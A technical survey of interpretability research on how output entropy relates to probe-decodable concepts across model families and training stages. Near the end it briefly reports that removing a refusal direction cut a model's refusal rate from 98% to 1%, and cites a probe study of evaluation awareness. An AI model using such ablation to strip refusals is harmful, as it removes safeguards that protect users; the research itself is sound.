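The late switch from English to Chinese in Llama 2 is nearly the reverse case. It changes the top token and the language of the output but leaves the meaning intact. Entropy hardly changes, so a researcher who tracked only entropy through the last ten layers would miss the switch almost entirely.

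## How do architecture and model family change the relationship?

Models of the same size can differ almost threefold in how much their hidden states reveal about their prediction errors beyond what the output shows. The differences don't follow size, and researchers haven't traced them to any one architectural feature. They know much less about whether families differ in how output entropy relates to how well named concepts can be decoded. In the six-model study of dates and places, the link had the same sign in all four families, but most other comparisons across families measure only entropy or only decoding.

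### What hidden states add to confidence

*Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026), a single-author study of 25 models, makes the broadest comparison. It tests how well a linear probe can predict a model's loss at each token after controlling for the model's confidence. Loss measures prediction quality rather than a concept such as truth or grammar, so a rare surname can produce a high loss even if the model has made no mistake in the ordinary sense.

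The method has five steps:

1. Run Wikipedia text through the model. At each token, record the loss, the probability of the top token and the length of the hidden state.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the loss from the other two numbers.
3. Label each token by whether its loss was higher than the regression predicted.
4. Train a linear probe to predict this label from the hidden state at one layer.
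5. On other text, calculate the partial correlation between the probe's score and the loss, controlling for the same two numbers.

A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities move together after removing what a third can explain. With one control z, it is

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose a probe's score has a correlation of 0.55 with the loss, and confidence has a correlation of −0.6 with the score and −0.7 with the loss. The partial correlation between the score and the loss, controlling for confidence, is then (0.55 − 0.42) / √(0.64 × 0.51), or about 0.23. More than half of the original correlation arose because the score and the loss are both correlated with confidence. Carmichael computes a partial correlation on ranks with two controls, and calls the result observability.

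The table shows how the correlation shrinks as controls are added:

| Controls | GPT-2 124M | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.549 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Top token's probability | 0.283 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Top probability and hidden-state length | 0.282 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Both, plus output entropy | 0.196 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

Across 13 models in six families, the two standard controls accounted for an average of 57.7% of the raw correlation. A probe for errors may therefore mostly measure the model's confidence, which is a concern for any study that compares probes with entropy.

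Controlling for output entropy removes a further 31% of the remaining signal in GPT-2, 57% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 67% in Pythia-410M. The probe's signal therefore partly reflects how widely the output probabilities are spread, which the top probability captures only roughly. The loss in Qwen matters for the comparison between models because it brings Qwen's score below 0.15, and Carmichael treats scores of 0.15 or less as too weak to count. However, that threshold was set for the two standard controls.

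Entropy is likely to absorb much of the signal because, if a model's probabilities were correct given everything in its hidden states, the expected loss at each token would equal the output entropy, and nothing else in the hidden states would help predict it. Any correlation that remains after controlling for entropy may therefore come from information that the output doesn't fully use. It may also come from an imperfect control, since removing a linear relation between ranks can leave other relations behind.

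Carmichael also tested whether the extra information is still available at the end of the network, by training a small neural network to predict the loss from the last hidden state and controlling for its prediction as well. With this added control, 0.099 of the probe's 0.290 remained in the smallest GPT-2, and 0.174 of 0.290 remained in the largest. Some information about the loss therefore seems easier to read in the middle of the network than at the end, as with many concepts.

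GPT-2 seems to make little use of the probe's direction. Deleting it raised the loss by only 0.010, about twice as much as deleting a random direction. Deleting a direction that tracks confidence had an effect 57 times as large.

### Network shape in the Pythia family

The Pythia models are useful for studying architecture because they share their tokenizer, their type of training data and most of their training procedure. The learning rate still varies with model size. The next table gives each model's observability, and what is left of it after the control based on the last hidden state:

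| Pythia model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Width of hidden state | Observability | After last-layer control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| 1.4B, duplicates removed from training data | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
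| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 5,120 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

All three runs with 24 layers and 16 heads score about 0.10, while the others score between 0.21 and 0.38. Size can't explain this, because the 1B model scores higher than both the smaller and the larger low-scoring models. No layer of the low-scoring models did much better, and nonlinear probes raised their scores only to 0.139 and 0.172. The signal in the 1.4B model is probably real, since probes trained on shuffled labels never exceeded 0.051.

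It is less clear that the shape causes the low scores. No other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the data don't show whether the cause is depth, the number of heads, or some other feature of these models. Carmichael reports a p-value of 0.036, or 1 in 28, because there are 28 ways to choose two of the eight sizes. But this assumes that someone had singled out the shape with 24 layers and 16 heads in advance. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also share a shape, so if shape had no effect, the two lowest scores would belong to models of the same shape 2 times in 28, or about 7% of the time. The third low-scoring run makes a fluke in the training of the 1.4B model less likely, but it doesn't test another shape.

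The amount of probe training data could also matter. For Qwen 2.5 0.5B, observability stayed near 0.15 with up to about 400,000 training tokens, then rose to 0.215 at about 540,000 and 0.248 at about 900,000. The study's standard budget of 350 tokens per hidden dimension comes to only about 360,000 tokens for Pythia-410M. Carmichael argues that too little data doesn't explain the low scores, and GPT-2 124M scored 0.290 with only about 270,000 tokens. Still, testing Pythia-410M with a larger budget would be useful and take little compute.

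### How the scores change during training

Carmichael followed the 1B and 1.4B Pythia models, which have hidden states of the same width, through ten checkpoints. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits, so lower is better.

| Training step | Observability, 1B | Perplexity, 1B | Observability, 1.4B | Perplexity, 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.315 | 1,425 | 0.297 | 1,661 |
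| 1,000 | 0.303 | 139 | 0.314 | 136 |
| 8,000 | 0.242 | 32.3 | 0.156 | 30.4 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 27.8 | 0.123 | 25.4 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 25.1 | 0.113 | 22.5 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 22.9 | 0.214 | 20.6 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 20.4 | 0.125 | 18.4 |
| 143,000 | 0.246 | 20.6 | 0.106 | 18.4 |

Both models start with high scores, so a network with 24 layers and 16 heads can produce them. Carmichael concludes that training later erases the signal in the 1.4B model, but the scores fluctuate too much to be sure. The 1.4B model's score almost doubles between steps 32,000 and 64,000 and then falls again, while the 1B model's score falls to 0.134 at step 16,000 and recovers. Both models would have failed if training had stopped at step 16,000 and passed if it had stopped at step 64,000.

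From step 1,000 to the end of training, the 1.4B model's loss fell from about 7.1 to 4.2 bits per token while observability fell by two-thirds. Carmichael didn't track average output entropy, but it probably fell too, since it tends to match average loss in well-trained models. If so, entropy fell while probes got worse at predicting the remaining errors.

A falling score doesn't necessarily mean that the hidden states lost information. The target changes at every checkpoint because it is the part of the loss that confidence doesn't predict. At step 256, the model predicts text very badly, so its hidden states may contain a lot of information that the model doesn't yet use in its output. If the model later uses that information, the probe can add less to what confidence already predicts. A model whose output made perfect use of its hidden states would score close to zero after controlling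 for entropy.

The raw correlations don't settle which explanation is right, because Carmichael trained the probes on the leftover loss. Probes trained on the full loss would help. If these probes predicted the loss well in the 1.4B model before any controls, and confidence and entropy then explained their success, the output would be using the information. If they predicted it poorly, the information would be missing or hard to read.

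### Differences between families

Outside Pythia, observability varies widely between families and, in Llama, within one:

| Family | Observability |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.215 (0.5B), 0.275 (1.5B), 0.263 (3B), 0.255 (7B), 0.214 (14B) |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 0.286 (1B), 0.091 (3B), 0.093 (8B) |
| Gemma 3 | 0.388 (1B), 0.191 (4B) |
| GPT-2 | 0.290 (124M), 0.279 (355M), 0.286 (774M), 0.290 (1.5B) |
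| Mistral | 0.313 (7B) |
| Phi-3 | 0.300 (3.8B) |

At 3 billion parameters, Qwen scores 2.9 times as high as Llama. Carmichael trained seven probes on each, and the lowest Qwen score (0.225) is well above the highest Llama score (0.102). A lucky starting point for the probe therefore doesn't explain the gap, but the comparison includes only one trained model from each family.

The comparison between Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B counts against the claim in the paper's title. Both have 32 layers, 32 heads and hidden states of width 4,096, but Mistral scores 0.313 and Llama scores 0.093. Their shape can't explain this difference, so it must come from training, the tokenizer or finer details of the design. No shape fails in every family, either. The two low-scoring Llama models have 28 layers with 24 heads and 32 layers with 32 heads, and Pythia models with the latter shape do reasonably well.

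Gemma 3 1B's high score is misleading because a probe with random weights scored 0.213 on its hidden states. Random probes scored close to zero on most other models tested.

A permutation test that randomly shuffles the family labels of 13 of these models gives a p-value of 0.006 for differences between families. But three of the six families have only one model in the test, so Carmichael relies mainly on the Pythia models and the comparison at 3 billion parameters.

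The results also depend on the text. Probes trained on Wikipedia kept 45% to 75% of their score on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages, in every model tested except Gemma 3 1B. But when Carmichael trained new probes on C4, five of seven models scored slightly below zero, including Mistral 7B and two Qwen models. Carmichael attributes this to C4's noisier text. A model that scores well on one kind of text can appear to have no signal on another, so observability isn't a fixed property of an architecture.

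Even in high-scoring models, the probes detect only some errors. When a monitor flagged 10% of GPT-2's tokens and any token with above-median loss counted as an error, the errors that the probe caught and confidence missed made up 10.3% of all errors, compared with 8.1% for a random ranking. On TruthfulQA, the probes barely distinguished wrong confident answers from right ones, with AUCs of 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556 in instruction-tuned Qwen, Mistral and Phi models. A probe for unexpectedly high loss seems to miss fluent misconceptions, which may have low loss at every token.

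### Grammar in 25 models

A model with low observability can still represent concepts well. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, which scored only about 0.09 in Carmichael's test, are among the five models with the clearest grammar signal in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*. That study covers 25 base models from the GPT-2, Llama, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen3 families, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters.

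Its probe is simpler than most. The researchers average the hidden states of grammatical sentences and subtract the average for ungrammatical ones, which gives a single direction. They classify a sentence as grammatical if its centred hidden state has a positive projection onto this direction. They take each hidden state from the last layer, at the sentence's final punctuation mark.

In the main test, they fitted the probe to examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then applied it to 67 datasets that each target one type of error. A probe succeeded on a dataset if it was significantly better than probes trained on shuffled labels, by at least five percentage points. The success rates of 13.4% to 94.0% reported earlier are the share of datasets on which probes succeeded, not their accuracy. Even in the five strongest models, successful probes averaged only about 67% accuracy on English.

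Model size accounted for 59% of the variation in success rate between models in a second experiment, in which the researchers fitted each probe to a single dataset and tested it on that dataset and on others. Family or training must matter too, because Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate, 94.4%, although the study includes larger models. The study can't separate the effects of design and training data, because the families differ in both.

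Families differ more clearly in how well the grammar signal carries over to other languages. In the two Llama models, probes trained on English and tested on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin had only slightly lower success rates than probes trained on the test language. In OLMo 7B and Qwen3 4B, the drop was sharp. The researchers point to Llama's multilingual training, but Qwen3's training data is also multilingual, so this can't be the whole explanation.

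Size also changes how the probe compares with the output. Using pairs of matching grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the researchers measured how often the probe preferred the grammatical one and how often the model gave it a higher probability. Depending on the model, the probe did anywhere from 13.4 percentage points worse than sentence probability to 6.9 points better. Its advantage tended to grow with model size, with a correlation of 0.79. Small models may do better on sentence probability because it adds up evidence from every token, while the probe uses only the last hidden state.

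The probe detected more than how probable a sentence was. In one test, the researchers trained it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. If it had relied on probability, its predictions should have reversed on ordinary sentences, but its accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points.

Some family differences may reflect the choice of layer. Skean and colleagues found that intermediate layers usually do better than the last one, and a test that uses only the last layer favors models in which grammar is still easy to decode there. The study also didn't measure output entropy, so although it shows that grammar becomes easier to decode in larger models, it doesn't show whether this effect is stronger in models with lower entropy.

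### Entropy traces and idiom probes

*Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* does measure output entropy in several families, but without concept probes. The next table sets the changes in entropy described earlier, from the first fifth of a TruthfulQA answer to the last, beside answer length and average entropy:

| Model | Layers | Answer length | Mean output entropy | Change during answer |
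|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 360 tokens | 0.570 | −0.388 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 28 | 26 tokens | 0.124 | −0.526 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 133 tokens | 0.678 | +0.489 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28 | 431 tokens | 0.374 | +0.255 |

The paper attributes these patterns to architecture, but the answers also differ greatly in length. The last fifth of a 26-token answer is about five tokens, which may do little more than finish a sentence, while the last fifth of Qwen's answer is about 86 tokens and could introduce new points. It would be fairer to give every model the same text or compare answers of similar length.

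The DeepSeek model is a Qwen model that its developers trained further on another model's output. It has as many layers as Qwen3 1.7B, yet its entropy changes in the opposite direction. This suggests that training and answer style matter at least as much as depth.

The study also links higher entropy to larger changes in the hidden state. Gemma has the highest entropy and by far the largest changes, but Llama has the smallest changes and the second-highest entropy. Hidden states have an average length of about 13 in Llama and 6,420 in Gemma, so raw distances can't be compared across families.

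Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) trained concept probes on two of the same families, using 20 ordinary sentences, such as "the dog is outside", and 20 idiomatic ones, such as "bite the bullet". For each layer, they averaged the hidden states over each sentence, kept the 15 coordinates that contributed most to the variation between sentences, and trained a linear classifier to recognise idioms.

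In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy rose with depth and reached 0.975 (39 of 40 sentences) between layers 12 and 16. In Gemma 3 1B, accuracy peaked at 0.85 before the first layer, then generally declined and ended near chance. The vectors before the first layer only identify individual words, so Gemma's best result must come from differences in vocabulary between the two lists rather than from a representation of whether a phrase is an idiom.

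The decline in Gemma may not mean that the information disappears. The probe uses 15 of 1,152 coordinates, chosen for how much they vary, not how well they distinguish idioms, so information about idioms could move into coordinates that vary less. The distance between the average idiomatic sentence and the average ordinary one grew until the second-to-last set of hidden states, then dropped sharply. With only 40 sentences, each mistake also changes the accuracy by 2.5 points.

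The two studies measure changes along different dimensions. From the start of an answer to its end, entropy falls in Llama and rises in Gemma. From the first layer to the last, a concept becomes easier to decode in Llama and harder to decode in Gemma. A model could therefore show both trends without any token at which low entropy and clear concepts occur together.

The models and texts differ as well. The entropy study used instruction-tuned models that wrote long answers to factual questions, while Bollepally and colleagues used base models that read short phrases. Only two families appear in both studies, so the trends had about an even chance of matching by coincidence, and a match is weak evidence. A proper test would measure next-token entropy and idiom decodability on the same sentences in the same models, and would use many more than two.

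### Why entropy is hard to compare across tokenizers

Even a study that measured both output entropy and representation quality in every model family would have to account for differences between tokenizers. Entropy per token depends on how a model divides text, so two models can make identical predictions about words and still have different average entropies per token.

Suppose the next word is equally likely to be "sunlight", "sunrise", "moonlight" or "moonrise". One model has a token for each word. Another splits each word in two:

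| | First token | Second token | Total for the word | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per word | 2 bits | – | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Two tokens per word | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit |

The second model's entropy per token is half as high, although it is no more certain of the next word. The tokenizer also changes where the uncertainty about a concept appears. If the concept is whether the word refers to the sun or the moon, the between-class entropy is 1 bit for both models. In the model with one token per word, this bit is half the entropy at that token. In the other model, it is all the entropy at the first token and none at the second. A study that compares a probe with next-token entropy could therefore find different relationships in two models that represent the concept equally well.

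The maximum possible entropy depends on vocabulary size. It is about 15 bits for Mistral 7B (32,000 tokens), 17 bits for Llama 3.1 (about 128,000), and 18 bits for Gemma 3 (about 262,000). Dividing entropy by this maximum doesn't make the models comparable, because an even choice between two tokens is 1 bit in any vocabulary but would become 0.067 for Mistral and 0.056 for Gemma.

It is better to add up the entropy over a passage and divide by its length in characters or bytes, which gives the same result for both models in the example. However, the sum equals a model's uncertainty about whole words only when averaged over text the model generates itself. Suppose "sun" could continue in two ways but "moon" in only one. On a fixed text that always mentions the moon, the sum for the model with split words would leave out the extra uncertainty that follows "sun". Loss doesn't have this problem,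 because the losses of a word's tokens add up to the loss of the whole word if the tokenizer splits it in only one way.

Models split words into tokens differently, but for a named concept, researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by comparing the probabilities of whole answers. They can list the possible answers, multiply the token probabilities within each, add the probabilities of answers in the same class, and calculate the entropy over classes. This measures the same uncertainty in every model.

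The four small models in the TruthfulQA study received prompts of 16 to 46 tokens, partly because each model family wraps questions in its own chat format. Differences between the models in entropy at the start of an answer may partly reflect that format.

Rank correlations within a model don't depend on the scale of its entropies, so Carmichael's scores are easier to compare across families than average entropies. They still depend on the tokenizer. The end of a split word is often easy to predict, and a tokenizer that splits more words adds more of these tokens to the test. Tokenizer differences could therefore contribute to the gap between Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They can't explain the results within Pythia, or why Llama 3.2 1B scores three times as high as Llama 3.2 3B, because the models in each comparison share a tokenizer.

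## How do pretraining and post-training change the relationship?

Pretraining generally makes concepts easier to decode and lowers average entropy, but the two don't change in step. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, often lowers entropy sharply while leaving the model's representation of truth largely intact. Most of the evidence comes from studies that measured only entropy or only representation quality, often on different models.

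### When training acts on a concept

A rising probe score shows that a concept has become easier to read, but not when training was working on it. Wang and colleagues, who trained the twelve Pythia probes described at the start, developed a measure for this called Concept Energy. It compares the directions that a probe reads with the directions to which the next-token loss is most sensitive. They calculate it at each layer and checkpoint as follows:

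1. Train a linear probe for the concept, and take the k directions in the hidden space that its weights pick out. Call these directions U.
2. At several thousand positions in Wikipedia text, calculate the gradient g of the loss with respect to the hidden state. The gradient points in the direction where a small change raises the loss fastest.
3. Calculate the share of the squared gradients that lies along the probe's directions: π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖².
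4. Divide π by k/d, the share that k random directions would capture on average in d dimensions, and take the base-2 logarithm.
5. Do the same for a control probe trained on random labels, and subtract its result.

For example, a part-of-speech probe on Pythia-1B has 15 directions in a 2,048-dimensional space, so 15 random directions would capture about 0.7% of the squared gradients. If the probe's directions capture eight times that share and the control's capture four times, the Concept Energy is log₂ 8 − log₂ 4 = 3 − 2 = 1. Positions where the model is confidently right have almost no gradient, so the measure mostly reflects positions where the model is uncertain or wrong.

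Wang and colleagues followed Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B through 19 checkpoints. They compared the time of the first clear peak in Concept Energy with the time when decodability rose most steeply. The peak usually came first, but the result depends on which feature of the energy curve they used:

| Feature of the energy curve | Pythia-410M: before, same time, after | Pythia-1B: before, same time, after |
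|---|---|---|
| First peak | 11, 1, 0 | 9, 2, 1 |
| Highest peak | 8, 2, 2 | 7, 3, 2 |
| Half of the total energy reached | 4, 5, 3 | 4, 5, 3 |

About 45% of the curves for individual layers have more than one peak, so choosing the first peak favours an early date. Wang and colleagues chose it because their hypothesis concerns the first time the loss becomes sensitive to a concept. The evidence that training continues to act on concepts is stronger. From step 64 onward, Concept Energy was positive in 90% of measurements for the larger model and 87% for the smaller one, including long after many probe scores had levelled off. A flat probe score therefore doesn't mean that training has stopped acting on a concept. The study measured decodability but not output entropy.

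### Does decodability improve before the output does?

Wang and colleagues also compared the model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement with a probe that predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. In Pythia-410M, the probe's score rose fastest around step 300, while the model's accuracy at preferring grammatical sentences rose fastest around step 1,400. The real gap may be smaller, because a classifier that saw only the last word before the verb reached 84.7% accuracy, and the probe took about 1,000 steps to rise above that and reach 93%.

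Early in training, the models' predictions moved towards the overall frequencies of tokens, whatever the context. They came closest at step 256 in Pythia-410M and step 128 in Pythia-1B, then moved away as the models learned to use context. Probes could still read a token's frequency from the hidden states nearly as well after this change. Using context probably lowered average entropy, but Wang and colleagues measured the distance between distributions, not entropy.

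Ravulapalli and Chadha come closer to measuring both sides of the relationship on the same prompts. They ran 400 of their prompts about six entities' tasks through each of several Pythia-1.4B checkpoints. For the prompts the model answered wrongly, the last two columns below show how often a probe identified the right task and how often the right task had at least one-sixth of the output probability.

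| Training step | Wrong answers | Probe was right | Right task had at least 1/6 probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | 23% | 14% |
| 8,000 | 321 | 23% | 15% |
| 32,000 | 306 | 51% | 15% |
| 143,000 | 272 | 83% | 31% |

Between steps 8,000 and 32,000, the probe's accuracy on these errors more than doubled, but the model was no more likely to give the right task substantial probability. Its output improved later, and by less. The comparison is imperfect because the model made different errors at each checkpoint and the researchers chose the probe's layer separately each time.

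They also tried to correct the errors by pushing the hidden state towards the right task. This worked on 9 of 324 errors at step 1,000, 239 of 298 at step 8,000 and 241 of 271 at the end. When they pushed towards the task the probe had picked, they corrected only 56 errors at step 8,000 but 174 at the end. By step 8,000, later layers could already usually produce the right answer after a push towards the right task. Much of the later gain may therefore have come from hidden states that identified the right task more reliably. In Pythia-6.9B, pushes towards the right task also became much more effective after step 8,000, so this explanation may not hold at every size.

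Decodability doesn't improve in every model or for every target. The same probes stayed near or below the one-in-six baseline throughout training in the 160M and 410M Pythia models. In the small transformers discussed earlier, truth became decodable only well after the models had memorised the facts. Probes for unexpected loss got worse as Pythia-1.4B trained.

A probe's score can also rise because the probe needs fewer examples. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* separates these effects for model size. With a million labels, a truth probe's error (1 minus its AUC) was 0.18 on Qwen2.5 0.5B and 0.056 on the 72B model. To reach half of its possible improvement over chance, the probe needed about 8,200 labels on the smaller model and about 240 on the larger one. If probes also need fewer labels on later checkpoints, a study with a small training set will exaggerate how much the hidden states improved.

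### Three phases in the spread of hidden states

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, describe an "entropy-seeking" phase of pretraining. The name refers to the spread of hidden vectors, not to uncertainty about the next token. Their main measure, RankMe, is a form of matrix-based entropy:

RankMe = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

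Here p_i is the share of the hidden states' variance along the i-th main direction. RankMe is 100 if the variance is spread equally over 100 directions, and close to 1 if nearly all of it lies along one.

They calculated RankMe from the last hidden states of web texts at checkpoints of OLMo and Pythia models. The loss fell almost steadily, but RankMe went through three phases:

- **Warmup.** RankMe drops quickly while the learning rate is still rising. Models at this stage produce repetitive text that ignores the context.
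- **Entropy-seeking.** RankMe grows two- to threefold. The models' probabilities increasingly match those from a lookup of short phrases in the training data.
- **Compression-seeking.** RankMe falls as the variance concentrates along the leading directions. The match with the phrase lookup stops improving, but accuracy on the trivia questions of TriviaQA rises sharply.

The phases probably depend on the training setup. Li and colleagues reproduced them in a small linear model in which some classes were much more common than others and the hidden state had fewer dimensions than there were classes. Compression disappeared when they removed either condition or replaced the cross-entropy loss with squared error. In this model, expansion made predictions for common classes more confident, so the "entropy" of the hidden vectors can rise while output entropy falls.

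The spread of hidden states is also a poor guide to decodability. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance in OLMo-2 7B, its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell from 0.970 to 0.155. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, accuracy was 0.966. Most of the information needed for these questions must lie in directions with less variance, where a concept can become easier or harder to decode with little effect on RankMe. The study did not measure output entropy or the decodability of named concepts.

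### Why uncertainty grows as a model writes

Once a model has converged, its average entropy on its training text equals its average loss. Entropy calibration is the stricter requirement that a model's entropy on text it generates match its loss on human text. Base models usually fail this test because of the rise in entropy that Cao and colleagues found in generated text.

A model predicts each token from human text during training but from its own output during generation, where one odd token can make the next prediction worse. Cao and colleagues cite a bound on this effect: if the model's divergence from the true distribution is ε, its entropy at step t can differ from its loss by at most ε + √(εt). The possible gap grows with the length of the text even when ε is small.

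To estimate how fast more data should help, they imagine a model that loses its way whenever its context contains a token it saw only once in training. Suppose the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, and the training data contains m tokens. The chance of producing a token seen only once is then roughly proportional to

m^(1/α − 1)

In the programming data, α is about 1.5, so the exponent is −1/3 and eight times as much data halves the chance. In the Wikipedia and story data, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data barely reduces the chance.

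Measurements on models with up to 72 billion parameters roughly agree. The gap between entropy and loss shrank as a power of model size, with an exponent of about −0.3 for code and −0.05 for ordinary text, so a model ten times as large has a gap about 50% smaller on code but only 11% smaller on ordinary text. Other studies find that concepts become much easier to decode as models grow, so high entropy late in a generated text is a poor indicator of how well a model represents concepts. Comparing models on the same human-written text avoids this problem.

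Instruction tuning lowers entropy at the cost of higher loss, as noted earlier, and in the largest models entropy ended up below the loss. Cao and colleagues prove that this trade-off isn't inevitable in theory. Their procedure changes the probability of each candidate token y to

new p(y) ∝ p(y)^(1+a) · exp(−a · F(y))

where F(y) is the expected entropy of the rest of the text if the model chooses y, and a is a weight fitted at each step. When a is positive, this makes tokens that lead to uncertain text less likely. The procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor of F for every candidate token at every step. The study measured entropy and loss but not decodability.

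### Supervised tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which applies the ordinary cross-entropy loss to example answers. If 70% of the examples for a prompt give answer A, the model still minimizes the loss by assigning A a probability of 0.7.

Many developers then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). If π is the model being trained and π₀ is the model at the start of this stage, the loss for a pair is

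−log σ( β log [π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)] )

where σ is the logistic function and β sets the strength of the comparison. If one answer always wins, this loss keeps falling as the ratio of its probability to the other's grows. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead rewards answers that pass an automatic check, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. On reward alone, a model does best by always giving the answer most likely to pass. Both DPO and RLVR can therefore lower entropy even where the uncertainty was justified.

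The evidence largely fits this account. In a comparison of three models based on Mistral 7B, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the DPO model's confidence in the meaning of its answers was much less well calibrated than that of the base and SFT models. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured average token entropies of 1.175 nats in a base model, 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that the entropy of the first answer token fell at every stage in models based on Llama 3.1 8B. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured how far OLMo-2's repeated answers were from a distribution that the prompt asked for. The next table shows how each stage changed these measures, along with the spread of hidden states:

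| Measure | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy (Liu) | −10% | −26% | – |
| First-token entropy (*The Alignment Paradox*) | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Distance from the requested distribution (Jang and colleagues) | +0.085 | +0.090 | +0.031 |
| Spread of hidden states (Li and colleagues) | Rises | Rises | Falls |

The first-token entropies and the hidden-state measurements both come from Llama 3.1 8B models trained with versions of the Tülu 3 recipe. During SFT and DPO, the output became more certain while the hidden states spread out. This is further evidence that the two kinds of entropy measure different things.

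The size of the effect depends on the training recipe. Liu sampled ten answers per question and measured the share of questions for which all ten fell into one group of similar answers. This share rose from 1.0% in the base version of Qwen3-14B to 28.5% in the instruction-tuned version, but was only 0.5% in a Tülu 3 model. In the series of models Liu used to separate the training stages, the share was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. Liu concludes that DPO causes the loss of variety, but differences this small are weak evidence for a general rule.

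Reinforcement learning also affects entropy differently in different models. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar entropy collapses in Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 models, but a very different pattern in a distilled Llama model. When a model's outputs become less varied, it may solve fewer problems over many attempts. Li and colleagues found that after 2,400 steps of RLVR, their model solved more competition problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. They did not measure output entropy in this test.

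### Do probes still work after post-training?

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that a truth probe trained on a base model works about as well on the tuned model as the tuned model's own probe. Their truth direction is the average hidden state of true statements minus the average for false ones. They trained each probe on five datasets and tested it on a sixth. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B:

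| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Tuned probe on tuned model | Base probe on tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animals | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical elements | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

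The base model's truth direction also affects the tuned model's answers. Du and colleagues added or subtracted this direction to switch the tuned model's judgement of a statement between "TRUE" and "FALSE". On a scale where 1 is a complete change, the effect was between 0.66 and 0.90, compared with 0.62 to 0.88 for the tuned model's own direction. Besides retaining the old truth direction in a readable form, the tuned model therefore still responds to it in its later layers.

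Post-training can largely replace the direction for refusal while preserving another concept's direction in the same network. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused 98% of harmful requests. When Du and colleagues removed the model's own refusal direction from its hidden states, the refusal rate fell to 1%, but it fell only to 95% when they instead removed the refusal direction found in the base model.

A model can also change how it uses a concept while probes still decode that concept almost perfectly. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) studied models that judged claims made by people with different jobs. Probes identified the person's job with almost 100% accuracy at every stage from the base model to the final one. In the base model, the direction for high status pointed partly away from the direction for "false", with a cosine similarity of −0.24. At SFT, this opposition disappeared and the effect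 of status on the model's verdicts reversed. The behavioural effects were small, but probe accuracy alone would not have revealed either change.

Probe directions seem to change most during SFT. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on OLMo models to detect whether a prompt looked like a test. The directions after SFT, DPO and reasoning training were almost identical to each other, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. Their cosine similarity to the base model's direction was lower, at 0.72 for the 7B model and 0.83 for the 32B model.

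A researcher can follow such changes with a frozen probe, trained once and applied to every checkpoint, or with a probe retrained at each checkpoint. If only the concept's direction has moved, the frozen probe loses accuracy and the retrained one doesn't, so a drop in the frozen probe's score doesn't by itself show that the concept has become harder to decode. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that the two kinds of probe gave different trends during post-training. None of these comparisons includes output entropy.

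### Can entropy neurons explain the change in confidence?

Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence between base and tuned models. These neurons were a natural candidate because they can rescale the logits without changing what the rest of the hidden state represents, which would let a model become more confident but keep its truth direction. To find them, Du and colleagues took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights, then selected the ten with the least direct effect on the logits. The base and tuned versions of each model had mostly the same entropy neurons, with similar weights.

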